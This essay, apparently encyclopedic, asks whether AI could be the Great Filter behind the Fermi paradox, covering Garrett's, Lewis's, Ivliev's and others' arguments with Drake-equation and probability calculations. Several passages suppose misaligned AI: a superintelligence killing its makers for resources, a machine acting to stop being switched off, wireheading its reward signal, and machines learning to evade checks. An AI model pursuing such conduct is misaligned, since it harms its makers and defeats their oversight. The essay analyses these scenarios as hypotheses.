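- In a die-off, the population overshoots what the planet can support and falls to a fraction of its peak. Frank gives examples in which 70% or 90% of individuals die, and doubts that a complex civilisation could survive this.
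- In a collapse, the population rises rapidly, peaks and then drops steeply.
- In the last case, the civilisation switches to the cleaner resource and conditions seem to improve, but it has switched too late and collapses anyway.

Savitch, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Triggering A Climate Change Dominated "Anthropocene"*, built a more realistic successor for civilisations that burn fuel. Its variables are the population N, the carbon dioxide level P and the average temperature T, and a small zero marks the value of each at the start. The main equations are:

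dN/dt = min[R<sub>0</sub>N(1 + (P − P<sub>0</sub>)/ΔP), R<sub>0</sub>(N<sub>max</sub> − N)] − R<sub>0</sub>N((T − T<sub>0</sub>)/ΔT)<sup>2</sup>

dP/dt = C × N

The left-hand side of the first equation is the rate at which the population changes. R<sub>0</sub> is the growth rate before industry. The first expression in the square brackets adds the benefit of technology, using carbon dioxide as a rough measure of technology. For Earth, ΔP is 30 parts per million, so the first extra 30 parts per million double the growth rate. The second expression slows growth as the population approaches N<sub>max</sub>, the largest population the planet can support. The model uses the smaller of the two expressions.

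The last term lowers the growth rate as the planet warms. ΔT is the civilisation's tolerance for warming, which is 5°C for Earth. Warming of 2°C removes 16% of the original growth rate, 5°C removes all of it, and 10°C removes four times as much. In the second equation, C is the amount each individual adds to the carbon dioxide level per year. A climate model then calculates the temperature from the carbon dioxide level and the planet's distance from its star.

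The model, started from the conditions of 1820, closely matches the rise in human population and temperature over the last two centuries. That is a weak test, because Savitch and colleagues adjusted the growth rate and the emissions per person to fit those same increases.

Whether heat or crowding ends the growth depends mainly on one ratio:

γ = (D × C × N<sub>max</sub>) / (R<sub>0</sub> × ΔT)

D is the initial amount of warming for each extra unit of carbon dioxide. Savitch (2020), an undergraduate thesis with the same title, explains γ as the time the population takes to grow, divided by the time a fully populated planet would take to warm beyond what its inhabitants can tolerate. Warming stops the growth early if γ is far above 1, while the population fills the planet first if γ is far below 1. The best fit for Earth is a γ of 1.94. Planets that start with little carbon dioxide are at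 greater risk, because each extra unit warms them more.

In the 2021 model, a civilisation cannot change its fuel or remove carbon dioxide, so the temperature keeps rising as long as anyone is alive. The model can therefore show how soon trouble begins but not whether a civilisation would cope. The 2018 model allows a switch of fuel, but it was partly inspired by Easter Island, where, according to the university's account, the population fell from 10,000 to about 2,000. Archaeologists dispute that collapse. Merico (2017), in *Models of Easter Island*, also notes that most models of the island treat people and resources like predators and prey, a form of model that easily produces booms and crashes. Frank said that he and his colleagues were not predicting the history of any particular planet.

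### Modelling a machine transition

The same kind of equations could describe some parts of a machine transition. Computers need power, materials and cooling, so a model could track how fast a civilisation can build them and how many rival builders it can support. The model could also include knowledge. *Phase synchronization between culture and climate forcing* adds an equation for culture to a population model. Culture grows through innovation and shrinks when one generation fails to pass on what it knows. A similar pair of equations could track the capability of machines and their makers' understanding of them.

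The most useful quantity might again be a ratio of two times, such as the time that makers need to understand and correct a generation of machines divided by the time until the next generation arrives. If the ratio is above 1, the makers fall further behind with every generation. *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* makes a similar comparison for growing civilisations, which get into trouble when they need major innovations faster than they can produce them.

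The goals of the machines would be much harder to model. Carbon dioxide warms a planet whatever its inhabitants intend, so the modellers know the direction of its effect. But nobody knows whether more capable machines would on balance make their makers safer, for instance by helping to check other machines, or endanger them by learning to evade the checks. Two civilisations with the same energy supply, computers and growth rates could train their machines towards different goals and meet opposite fates. A capable enough machine might also overturn the model's assumptions, for example by inventing a new source of energy or controlling the size of its makers' population.

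### Dougan's depopulation hypothesis

Dougan's preprint *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations* (2026) extends one human trend, falling fertility, to every intelligent species. World fertility fell from 5.3 children per woman in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023, close to the 2.1 needed to keep a population steady. Dougan fits a curve to the decline and projects that fertility will settle at about 1.35. Each generation would then be about 64% as large as the one before, and the population would fall tenfold roughly every 150 years. It would drop to 10 million around 2550 and to 10,000, which he treats as the threshold of extinction, around 3000. If fertility settled at 0.6 instead, the population would reach 10,000 in 2434.

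Dougan gives four reasons to expect low birth rates among aliens too. A species that builds a civilisation will be at the top of its food chain, so it won't need many offspring to make up for losses to predators. Medicine will save more of its young, contraception will let it choose how many to have, and a comfortable life will make other activities more attractive than raising them.

The trend is real, but he extrapolates from about 60 years of data over nearly a thousand years. He also writes that fertility has fallen by 15% a year since 2016. That rate would have taken it from 2.5 to 1.1 in five years, but his own figures show a fall to 2.2. He says that no advanced economy has reversed a decline in fertility, but several rich countries did so temporarily during the mid-twentieth-century baby boom.

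Natural selection, which Dougan uses to explain small families, could also bring large ones back. Suppose 1% of people keep having three children per woman while everyone else has 1.35, and children have families the same size as their parents did. After six generations, or less than two centuries, the descendants of that 1% would be the majority and the total population would be growing again. Children often don't follow their parents in this, so it may not happen, but a thousand-year forecast of extinction depends on no such group persisting.

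The inference from humans to aliens is even weaker. Contraception lowers human birth rates partly because people want sex more often than they want children. In a species whose strongest desire was to have offspring, contraception might make little difference, and greater wealth might lead to larger families.

Writers who projected other human trends have predicted quite different futures. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2018) updates von Hoerner's 1975 calculations of the "doomsdays" that would follow if population and energy use kept growing. *Deforestation and world population sustainability* (2020) predicts that the loss of forests will cause an irreversible collapse within decades. Assuming that humans are typical, it puts the time a civilisation needs to go from a developed industrial age to being able to spread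 through its own solar system at about two centuries. *Footprints to singularity* predicted that the human population would peak between 2018 and 2023 at 7.2 to 7.6 billion. But the population passed 8 billion in 2022, and Dougan cites a United Nations forecast that it will keep growing until 2084.

Lehman, Loberg and colleagues (2021), in *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem*, find that cultural changes have altered the basic mechanisms of human population growth, producing three great breaks in its history. A curve fitted before one of these breaks would have predicted poorly what came after it, which suggests that such projections are fragile.

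Even if Dougan is right that the human population will shrink to extinction, his dates for this are centuries away, while Rees and Livio think machines may overtake humans within one or two centuries. The transition might be long over by then. Dougan answers that machines will remain unconscious tools and stop working when the last human dies, because otherwise we would see alien machines colonising the galaxy. But a machine doesn't need to be conscious to keep running or to spread.

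### Three invented species

Imagining species unlike our own helps show which of these arguments depend on human circumstances. The first has a single world government and no rival states. The equations for fuel and climate still apply to it, but Dick's Intelligence Principle loses much of its force, because no competitor will punish the species for waiting. It could spend 500 years on a step that humans rush through in five, though curiosity or convenience might still lead it to build the machines. Humans could learn from its records how the machines behaved in tests, but not how to persuade a rival to wait. A single government also has a disadvantage, since there is no independent society to learn from or turn to after a mistake. *Coupled Societies are More Robust Against Collapse* (Roman, Bullock and Brede, 2016) makes a related point using a hypothetical version of Easter Island.

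If a species lived and thought a thousand times more slowly than humans, and its population growth and emissions per individual slowed by the same factor, γ would stay the same. But 300 years of industry would stretch to 300,000. Savitch and colleagues ignore the natural removal of carbon dioxide because it takes about a million years, and over 300,000 years it would begin to matter. The slow species would therefore be in somewhat less danger from its own emissions than the model implies.

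A species that thought a thousand times more slowly than humans would have far more to fear from its machines. While its members did all the design work, design and correction would be equally slow, so the number of machine generations that passed while they corrected a mistake would be the same as for humans. Once machines designed their successors at electronic speed, that number could rise a thousandfold. Ten years of machine progress would feel to the species like less than four days. If such a species lost control of its machines, humans could not conclude that they would too, but they would have a reason to watch how quickly machines take over the work of designing machines.

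If the individuals of a species shared a single mind, their bodies would still eat, burn fuel and warm the planet. But Dougan's explanation of falling birth rates would hardly apply, because one mind would decide how many bodies to grow, with no parents weighing children against their own careers or leisure. The limits on brains that Rees and Livio describe would also matter less, since the mind could expand by adding bodies until communication delays between them slowed it down.

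This mind has never had to trust, employ or govern anyone, so its first thinking machine might be the first other mind it ever dealt with. Humans have long dealt with people whose aims conflict with their own, and have developed laws, contracts and audits to do so. They may be able to adapt some of these to machines, but they could not learn whether that works from the single mind's history, however detailed.

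## Whether machine intelligence could explain the silence

One proposed explanation for the silence is that machine intelligence destroys almost every civilisation that builds it. The transition would then be the Great Filter, or a large part of it. But a machine able to destroy its makers might also be able to settle the galaxy, in which case we should see the machines. People have replied that the machines might break down, stay at home, spread quietly, or travel so fast that nobody sees them coming.

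Any such explanation has to apply to almost every civilisation. Sandberg and colleagues note that the self-annihilation of 99% of other civilisations would do little to resolve the Fermi paradox. If the galaxy had produced 100 million civilisations, a million would remain, and any one of them could start Hart's wave of ships.

### Garrett's hypothesis

Michael Garrett, an astronomer at the Jodrell Bank Centre for Astrophysics in Manchester, bases his explanation of the silence on a chain of premises in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024). He first assumes that other technological civilisations arise in the Milky Way, and that they develop AI and then superintelligence early in their technical history.

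Garrett's next premise is that AI can advance faster than a civilisation can settle other planets. Progress in AI depends mostly on computation and data, so it can be very fast. Settlement is slower because it depends on energy, materials and survival in a harsh environment. Garrett thinks superintelligence could arrive within a few decades, while a self-sustaining settlement beyond Earth may take many decades or even centuries. He expects the same order everywhere, so each civilisation would meet superintelligence while it still lives on a single planet.

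Garrett then argues that a civilisation confined to one planet can lose everything at once, and describes two ways this could happen. Before AI becomes superintelligent, rival groups may use it as a weapon, and its rapid decisions could escalate a conflict into a nuclear war that destroys both the makers and their machines. A superintelligence, which would no longer need its makers, might kill them, for example with an engineered virus, because they use energy and space that it could use for computing. If the makers lived on several planets, some might survive a disaster on one planet and learn from it.

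From this Garrett concludes that almost all technological civilisations collapse within 100 to 200 years of becoming able to communicate by radio. He puts that lifetime into the Drake equation:

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| New planets suited to life in the galaxy each year (R\* × f<sub>p</sub> × n<sub>e</sub>) | 0.1 | Garrett calls this relatively well established |
| Chance that such a planet produces a technological civilisation (f<sub>l</sub> × f<sub>i</sub> × f<sub>c</sub>) | 0.1 | An assumption that Garrett calls highly optimistic |
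| Longevity (L) | 100 to 200 years | Garrett's scenario for AI |
| Civilisations detectable now (N) | 1 to 2 | The product of the three values above |

The first two values give one new civilisation per century. If each lasts a century or two, only one or two exist at any time, which Garrett says is consistent with the failure of radio searches to find any.

It is consistent, but so are very different assumptions. Garrett acknowledges that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude below 0.1 for the second factor. If that factor were one in a million, civilisations could last 10 million years on average and there would still be only one at a time. The first factor is also uncertain. In a later paper, Garrett takes it from Sagan's 1973 article on detecting advanced civilisations, which appeared two decades before astronomers found the first planet around another Sun-like star. Frank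 and Sullivan's figure of 60 billion habitable-zone planets, spread over 10 billion years, would give about six a year. With that rate and Garrett's other values, the galaxy would contain 60 to 120 civilisations.

Radio searches aren't sensitive enough to test whether civilisations are short-lived. Garrett points out that present telescopes cover little of the sky at once, and that radio leakage as weak as ours would be extremely hard to detect even from nearby stars. If civilisations lasted 20,000 years instead of 200, Garrett's birth rate would give 200 in the galaxy. The nearest would typically be about 3,000 light-years away, so we probably wouldn't have noticed them either.

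The timing premise is a generalisation from one planet, where neither event has happened yet. A species with a habitable moon nearby might settle it before building computers, and one with no rivals might take centuries over a step in AI that humans rush. Garrett also expects AI to be an important tool for settling space, so the technology that creates the danger might shorten the time a civilisation spends on one planet. The exceptions matter because a birth rate of one civilisation per century adds up to 100 million over the galaxy's history. If one in a thousand settled other planets first, 100,000 civilisations would have done so.

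### The expansion objection

One of the two disasters that Garrett describes is a nuclear war, which would leave ruins. In the other, a superintelligence releases a virus and would still exist afterwards. Garrett writes of the demise of both biological and machine civilisations, but he doesn't explain what would kill a superintelligence that had outlived its makers. He even says that such a machine civilisation would be especially well adapted to space and could spread through the galaxy. He then takes the absence of civilisations spanning whole star systems or galaxies as support for a filter that stops a technological civilisation within a few centuries.

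That absence is evidence that something stops civilisations or that few ever arise, but it is poor evidence that a hostile superintelligence stops them. Gregory Lewis's *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2012) developed this objection from a parenthetical remark by Robin Hanson. Hanson had warned that some disaster might await civilisations like ours, but added that it "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". "Unfriendly" here means that the machine's goals are incompatible with its makers' flourishing. Lewis reasoned that an unfriendly AI that spreads between the stars is itself the expanding, lasting life that the Great Filter is supposed to prevent, even though its makers fail to pass the filter. Hassabis made the same argument at Davos in 2026.

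The objection depends on the machine spreading. The usual reason to expect this is that more energy and matter help with almost any goal, whether making paper clips or proving theorems. Copies around other stars would also protect the machine against local accidents. Machines can be switched off during long journeys and need no air or food. The physicist Frank Tipler argued in 1980 that self-copying probes could spread through the galaxy in a wave that nothing would stop, since each arrival leads to further launches. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) discusses the astronomer David Kipping's extension of this reasoning to travel between galaxies, which means that civilisations in other galaxies could also have started a wave.

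Lewis argues that the more confident someone is that the Great Filter lies ahead of humanity's stage, the less they should believe that expanding AI is the main danger civilisations face. If the filter is late, many civilisations would have reached our stage, and if a large share of them had produced expanding hostile machines, we should see some. Someone confident that expanding AI is the main danger should therefore conclude that few civilisations get this far and that most of the filter is early.

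The table below uses a simple calculation to show how strong the trade-off is. The rows give the number of civilisations that reached humanity's stage near enough and early enough for us to see what followed. The columns give the chance that each one ends by producing an expanding hostile machine. The entries give the chance that we would see no such machines.

| Civilisations at humanity's stage | 50% produce an expanding hostile machine | 10% do | 0.1% do |
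|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 35% | 99% |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 37% |

The silence is therefore compatible with there being many civilisations, or with civilisations often producing hostile machines that expand, but not with both. Lewis gives an extreme example of the second possibility. Suppose a planet has a 1 in 10<sup>100</sup> chance of producing intelligent life, and intelligent life has a one in ten chance of surviving an intelligence explosion. The sky would be empty even though machines destroyed 90% of the few civilisations that arose.

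The trade-off does not apply to machines that destroy their makers without expanding. Anyone who argues that AI is a late filter has to show that nearly all machines are like this, or that they expand without being visible to us.

### Machines that stop

Perhaps the machines kill their makers and then break down. This is easiest to imagine if they become dangerous before they become self-sufficient. An AI that runs a nuclear arsenal or designs a virus may still depend on people to run its power stations and make its chips, and it would stop soon after they died. Garrett's nuclear war is a disaster of this kind. The unconscious tools that Dougan expects would also stop, without any violence, once their makers died out. But his case for them rests partly on the absence of alien machines, so using them to explain that absence would be circular.

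A disaster involving early machines that still depend on their makers is quite plausible for some civilisations. To explain the silence, it would have to happen to nearly all of them before they built a machine that could maintain itself, and leave no one to try again. Suppose a war leaves survivors who need 10,000 years to rebuild, and each attempt has only a 10% chance of producing self-sufficient machines. The civilisation would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts, which would take 220,000 years, a very short time compared with the age of the galaxy.

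A superintelligence might also choose not to expand beyond its own star system. A comment under the forum version of Lewis's post, *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, points out that the machine's goals may not require resources from elsewhere. One example is wireheading, in which a machine takes control of its own reward signal, sets it to the maximum, and may then have no reason to seek anything else.

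*Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* objects that an AI is unlikely to be aggressive enough to kill its creators and yet not expand at all. This is persuasive if the machine killed them for their energy and space, as in Garrett's scenario, because other stars offer far more of both. It is less persuasive if the deaths were an accident, or if the machine acted only to stop its makers from switching it off. Even then, a machine that acts to keep its reward signal running has reason to send out a few probes and start a colony elsewhere, as precautions against asteroids and the ageing of its star.

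Some machines might still shut down or lose interest after killing their makers. It is much harder to see why all of them would, since different species would have built them by different methods and given them different goals. The post concludes that either AI must be lethal both to its makers and to itself, or humanity is the first species in the galaxy to reach this threshold. It favours the second view.

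### Machines that stay at home

Hanson's objection was about a super-AI whose use of resources would be visible. It doesn't apply to a machine that runs indefinitely without seeking more resources. In Scientific American, Rees and Livio suggest that machines replacing biological intelligence may explain where the aliens are. *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* reports their argument that machines may not be subject to the laws of evolution, so they need not share the tendency of living things to spread.

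Natural selection can begin to act on machines as soon as they copy themselves and the copies differ, even though a designed machine need not want to expand. If 99 machines stay at home and one sends out copies that do the same, after a few million years almost all machines will be descendants of that one. The majority that stayed at home would explain an empty sky only if they stopped the expanding one or it never existed.

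Machines might also decide against expansion because they think about it more clearly than their makers did. The astrophysicist Sergey Popov argued for this in a Russian science newspaper in May 2026, and *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) summarises his argument. As a civilisation becomes too complex for its members to manage, they hand more of its strategic decisions to AI. If the main motives for settling the galaxy are prestige and romance, a rational AI will see no point in it. This would explain the silence even if the makers survive and live comfortably under their machines' guidance.

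Sergey Ivliev, an independent researcher, agrees that a rational machine might reject an empire built for prestige. But he replies that what is rational depends on a civilisation's goals. One that wants to survive, or to preserve what it knows, has a reason to place backups around other stars. He puts this as a condition:

pV > c

V is the value the civilisation places on its own long-term survival and on preserving its knowledge. p is the chance, in any given billion years, that a catastrophe in one place would end the civilisation if it had no backups. c is the fraction of its energy budget that a backup programme would use. Ivliev calculates that c would be tiny for an advanced civilisation, so even a small risk would make backups worthwhile.

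The condition leaves out the risk that the backups create. An order sent to a colony 100 light-years away takes a century to arrive, and a machine that can copy and repair itself might change in that time and become a rival. A civilisation that feared rivals more than accidents could rationally stay home. Popov's argument may therefore be right about some careful civilisations. To explain the silence, though, it would need every civilisation to weigh these risks the same way, but Ivliev points out that a minority with different values could seed a large region over millions of years.

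John Smart's transcension hypothesis is that advanced civilisations turn inward, towards ever denser and more efficient computation. The physical motive is speed, because signals take time to travel and a mind spread over several light-years would think far more slowly than a compact one. Smart explicitly makes the claim universal, writing in his paper's subtitle that sufficiently advanced civilisations "invariably leave our universe". Ivliev replies that a civilisation could do most of its computing in one compact place and still use a little energy for probes and archives elsewhere. The hypothesis could rule this out only if inward computation were the better use of every unit of energy.

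Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković proposed in 2017 that civilisations are waiting for the universe to cool. They called this the aestivation hypothesis, after the word for sleeping through a hot season. The minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information is proportional to temperature, so a computer in a colder universe could in principle do more with the same fuel. Space is now at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. When it has cooled to a hundredth of that, the same energy could erase up to a hundred times as many bits. A civilisation that cared only about the total amount of computing it could ever do might save its fuel until then.

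In 2019 Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel criticised the physics of the aestivation hypothesis in a published comment. Even if the physics were right, a patient civilisation would have a reason to act now. The Sun turns about 4 million tonnes of matter into light every second, and other stars waste fuel in the same way. A civilisation saving fuel for the far future would want to stop this waste, or to prevent others from taking the fuel, and doing either across a galaxy without leaving visible signs would be difficult. Impatient civilisations would have no reason to wait. So aestivation explains the silence only if every civilisation that could expand is both patient and unconcerned about the fuel it loses while waiting.

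### Expansion that nobody notices

Machines might also have spread through the galaxy without our knowing it. *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) reports simulations based on the Drake equation in which artificial intelligence dominated the Milky Way in most runs. It suggests that such machines would spread much faster than the species that built them, and that they would probably treat an unrelated biological species as neither a threat nor a resource, and would ignore or study it. The paper offers this as a resolution of the Fermi paradox, but indifference to humans wouldn't hide the machines from us. To go unnoticed, machines that were everywhere would also have to leave the stars and planets looking natural.

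In Ivliev's theory, "autonomous AI-cosmoindustry" is a civilisation's ability to maintain and extend AI-run industry beyond its home planet. He expects a civilisation that has this ability to expand through small probes, archives and modest factories, which would use little power and communicate rarely. Advanced civilisations would spread for safety and for science, and would not need to dismantle planets or enclose stars to do it.

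He estimates the cost using a probe with a mass of 10 kilograms. At 1% of the speed of light its energy of motion is

½ × 10 kg × (3 × 10<sup>6</sup> m/s)<sup>2</sup> = 4.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> joules

This is about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, which a large nuclear power station produces in roughly half a day. At 10% of the speed of light, the probe needs a hundred times as much energy, or nearly two months of the station's output. The slower probe would take 10,000 years to travel 100 light-years and 10 million years to cross the galaxy, about a thousandth of the galaxy's age. Ivliev counts about 10,000 target systems within 100 light-years, so one launch a year would cover them in 10,000 years. If each successful probe then built two or three more from local materials, there would be between a million and a billion sites within a few million years.

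These figures leave out the energy lost during launch and whatever the probe needs to slow down on arrival. A 10-kilogram object that can mine an unfamiliar asteroid and copy itself is far beyond present engineering. One commenter on the forum version of Lewis's post suggested that it may be impossible, because the smallest set of machines that can sustain an industry away from its home world might be too large for any starship. Unlike an explanation based on motives, a physical limit like this would apply to every civilisation. But it would explain the silence equally well if nobody had built an AI. Ivliev thinks no single probe would have to carry a complete industry, because partial copying, spare parts and local repair would be enough.

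Ivliev argues that expansion would be quiet, but that even quiet probes should have reached the Solar System by now if an old civilisation had sent them. Since we have no clear evidence of any, he concludes that probably no civilisation within reach of us ever achieved autonomous industry in space. He therefore places the filter before that achievement. His inference is weaker than he makes it sound, because he also acknowledges that searches for alien artefacts are underdeveloped and that a small inactive one could be very hard to find.

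Quiet probes are also a poor defence of the claim that hostile superintelligence is the filter. Low power and restraint make sense for a civilisation that wants backups and respects other life, but not for a machine maximising paper clips. If even one expanding machine in the galaxy's history had goals that more energy would always help it achieve, we should expect to see evidence of it.

Garrett has developed another way for machines to go unnoticed. In Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, he replaces a civilisation's longevity in the Drake equation with the time during which we could detect its technology. A very primitive technology is too faint for us to detect, and a very advanced one may use physics we don't know. If K measures the level of technology and α is its rate of growth, the time a civilisation spends between these limits is

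τ<sub>d</sub> = (1/α) × ln(K<sub>max</sub>/K<sub>min</sub>)

Garrett assumes technology improves a millionfold between the two limits, which takes about 20 doublings. The detection window is therefore about 20 times the doubling time. A civilisation is detectable for 2,000 years if its technology doubles every century, and for 100 years if it doubles every five years. If machines double their technology every year or faster, the window is 20 years or less. The result isn't very sensitive to the assumed improvement, because even a factor of 10<sup>15</sup> takes only 50 doublings.

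Garrett assumes a window of 100 to 200 years and the same birth rate as in his 2024 paper, and again gets one or two detectable civilisations. In the earlier paper the others are dead, whereas in this one they may be abundant and live for aeons, hidden from us beyond a "transcendence filter". Because the same calculation fits both fates, it can't be evidence for either.

Our own history gives the window some support. Garrett (2026), in *SETI's blind spot*, notes that between about 1930 and 1990 the Earth's radio emissions came mainly from a few powerful analogue transmitters. Since then we have shifted towards many weak digital devices, whose signals the usual searches are not designed to find. Garrett adds that megastructures and automatic beacons may outlast the civilisations that built them, and that waste heat is detectable whatever technology produces it. Even a computer based on unknown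 physics would have to get rid of its heat if that physics conserves energy. The window may therefore explain why we hear no radio signals, but not the absence of large structures or visitors, unless every long-lived civilisation also uses little energy.

### Expansion close to the speed of light

The last reply is that the machines do expand and would be visible, but may travel so fast that they arrive very soon after the light from their departure. Observers would exist only where the machines had not yet arrived, because the machines would turn any planet they reached into something else.

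How much this matters depends on speed. Take an expansion that began T years ago and has moved in all directions at a fraction v of the speed of light. For simplicity, ignore the expansion of the universe. We can see it if it started within T light-years of us, and it has already reached us if it started within v × T light-years. Volume increases with the cube of distance, so it has reached us from v<sup>3</sup> of the possible visible starting points. The share from which we can see it coming is

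1 − v<sup>3</sup>

Machines that began expanding 100 million years ago at half the speed of light would have reached us by now if they started within 50 million light-years. If they started between 50 and 100 million light-years away, we could see them, but they would not have arrived yet. That outer shell contains 87.5% of the volume within 100 million light-years. At 99% of the speed of light, the shell is only a million light-years thick and contains about 3% of the volume. These percentages don't depend on when the expansion began.

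Suppose now that the volume from which light has reached us contains ten such expansions on average, scattered at random:

| Speed, as a fraction of light speed | Share visible but not yet here | Chance that none has reached us | Chance that we see none, if none has reached us |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 99% | 0.005% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 29% | 0.02% |
| 0.9 | 27% | 0.07% | 7% |
| 0.99 | 3% | 0.006% | 74% |

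If the machines travel at half the speed of light or less, the objection holds, since we would almost certainly see some of them. If they travel at 99% of the speed of light, people on a planet the machines haven't yet reached should expect to see none. Those people could then infer little from the silence about how often machines take over.

But very few planets would have escaped. Multiplying the last two columns gives the chance that a planet is both untouched and under an empty sky, which is about 1 in 22,000 at every speed. Faster travel makes an untouched planet more likely to have an empty sky, but it makes untouched planets rarer by about the same factor. Commenters on the forum version of Lewis's post disagreed about whether that rarity should count. One side argued that it shouldn't, because only a civilisation on an untouched planet could ask the question. The other replied that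 if fast expansion were common, most civilisations with empty skies would have arisen much earlier, before the waves filled the universe. They disagree about how to reason from one's own existence, and the speed of the machines doesn't resolve that.

The speeds are speculative. One commenter imagined a tiny seed travelling at 99.9% of the speed of light, which would cross the galaxy only 100 years behind its own light, but said he didn't know how it could slow down. Others worried that gas between the stars would destroy it. Ivliev's probes travel at only 1% to 10% of the speed of light, slow enough for us to see nearly all such expansions long before they reached us. *AI x-risk is a possible solution to the Fermi Paradox* considers travel faster than light and through time, for which there is no known method.

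All the machines that expand would also have to do so fast. Even if many fast waves passed without warning, a single slow one in the right place would be visible for millions of years. Machines competing for resources would all have a reason to hurry, so this reply is less arbitrary than the claim that they all lose interest in expanding. It would still fail if their practical top speed were well below that of light.

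### The fate of the makers

None of these replies makes AI a convincing explanation of the silence by itself, because each requires nearly every civilisation, or nearly every machine, to behave in the same way. It doesn't follow that machines don't usually destroy their makers. In the table at the start, which separates survival from expansion, Lewis's objection is evidence that few civilisations end in the lower left cell, where the makers die and their machines expand. But the upper left cell, where the makers survive and expand, looks just as empty.

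A reader commenting on *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* asked whether an AI that had destroyed its makers would be more likely to expand than a civilisation that had avoided destruction. Suppose half of all makers survive the transition. If 90% of the machines that destroy their makers expand, but only 50% of the survivors do, then 83% of the civilisations that never expand still have living makers. If the two rates are reversed, the makers are dead in 83% of them. Nobody knows which is more likely to expand, and we would see the same silence in either case.

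## What the silence implies about humanity's own chances

Suppose N civilisations have reached humanity's present stage, near enough and long enough ago for us to see what followed, and a share s of them left something that visibly expands. Each one has a chance of 1 − s of leaving nothing of the kind, so the chance that none of them did is (1 − s)<sup>N</sup>. When s is small, this is almost exactly

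e<sup>−Ns</sup>

An empty sky is therefore likely only if N × s is small. The chance falls to 5% when N × s is about 3, so silence implies, at the conventional 95% confidence level, that s is below 3/N. If N is 1,000, s is below 0.003, so fewer than one civilisation in 300 expands. N is an average, so it can also be below one. If it is 0.01, there is only about a 1% chance that anyone else got this far within our view. We would then have about a 99% chance of seeing nothing even if every civilisation expanded, so the silence would be almost no evidence about s.

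The formula assumes that we would notice any expansion. In *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (2021), the physicist S. Jay Olson and the philosopher Toby Ord allow for imperfect searches by multiplying the exponent by the fraction of expanding civilisations that a search would detect. If a search would detect only one in ten, the limit for N = 1,000 rises from 0.003 to 0.03.

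Neither figure is a limit on the chance of survival, because s counts surviving makers and machine successors together. Let a be the chance that the makers survive, b the chance that a civilisation expands if they do, and c the chance that something expands if they don't. Then

s = ab + (1 − a)c

If s is below 0.003 and half of all surviving civilisations expand, fewer than 0.6% can have survived, and almost none of the others can have left machines that spread. But if only one in a thousand survivors expands, and only one in a thousand of the others leaves machines that spread, s is 0.001 whatever the value of a, so it stays below 0.003 even if every civilisation survives.

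People have drawn opposite conclusions from the silence. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* treats it as a reason not to fear a resource-hungry AI, because such a machine would be visible from far away. One reader replied that you could just as well argue that some civilisations must have wanted to expand but none has reached us, so something destroys them, and AI is a strong candidate. The reader thought both arguments equally unsound, since the first ignores that we see no surviving civilisations either, and the second ignores that we see none of the machines that would have destroyed them.

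s could be low without civilisations dying out. Kent (2011), in *Too Damned Quiet?*, suggests that intelligent species may reasonably fear advertising themselves and choose to be discreet. He also considers the grimmer possibility that natural selection on a cosmic scale tends to extinguish conspicuous species.

### When N is unknown

Since estimates of N run from far below one to many millions, the silence has to count as evidence about N and s at once. A small example shows how this works. Suppose civilisations are either rare (N = 0.01) or common (N = 1,000), and that expansion is either likely (s = 50%) or unlikely (s = 0.01%). The chance of an empty sky in each case is:

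| | Expansion is likely | Expansion is unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| **Civilisations are rare** | 99.5% | almost 100% |
| **Civilisations are common** | almost 0 | 90% |

Someone who starts by giving each of the four cases a probability of 25% has to give up only the one in which civilisations are common and expansion is likely. Their probability that expansion is likely falls from 50% to 34%. It would have fallen almost to zero if they had known that civilisations were common, but only to 47% if they had started out 90% sure that civilisations were rare.

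Sandberg and colleagues rely on this effect when they call pessimism about human survival based on the Fermi paradox "unfounded". They are so uncertain about how often life begins that they can account for most of the surprise by lowering their estimate of N. In the example, though, the silence still lowers the estimate of s somewhat, by an amount that depends on the starting probabilities. Ćirković (2009) claims in *Fermi's Paradox* that correctly resolving the paradox is certain to tell us something about humanity's future. That may be so, but the silence alone rules out only one of the four cases, and the other three have quite different implications for us.

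### Why life on Mars could be bad news

If new evidence showed that civilisations were common, the silence would become much more worrying. In *Where Are They?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008) therefore hoped that probes would find Mars lifeless. If life had begun there independently, two planets around one star would have passed the first step of the Great Filter. That would make it hard to believe that the origin of life was the improbable step, and more of the filter would probably lie ahead of us.

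Finding more complex life would be worse news. Microbes would remove only the earliest candidate for the filter, leaving complex cells, sexual reproduction and multicellular life as possible obstacles that we have already passed. A fossil of something like a vertebrate would remove most of those too. Life that travelled between Earth and Mars on a meteorite would not count, because life on both planets would still have a single origin.

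Bostrom accepts that a late filter would have to stop almost every civilisation. He therefore rules out asteroids and giant volcanic eruptions, which some civilisations would escape by luck, and collapses that a society recovers from within a few thousand years. He thinks the most likely candidate is a technology that virtually every advanced civilisation discovers and that almost always leads to disaster. He also counts a permanent global tyranny among the possible disasters.

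In the example above, suppose that finding life that arose independently on Mars is ten times as likely if civilisations are common as if they are rare. Finding it would then lower the probability that expansion is likely from 34% to 9%. Finding a sterile Mars would be weaker evidence in the other direction, because life might be absent there even if it is common on more habitable planets. Bostrom also warns that an early filter would not make us safe, because there could be a second one ahead.

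Olle Häggström and Vilhelm Verendel, of Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, checked whether the argument survives a formal treatment. Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, divide the path from a planet to a visible civilisation into three chances. In letters changed to fit those above, r is the chance that a suitable planet develops life at about the level of an amoeba, m is the chance that such life leads to technology like ours, and s is the chance that the resulting civilisation becomes visible across the universe. If there are M suitable planets, the chance of silence is

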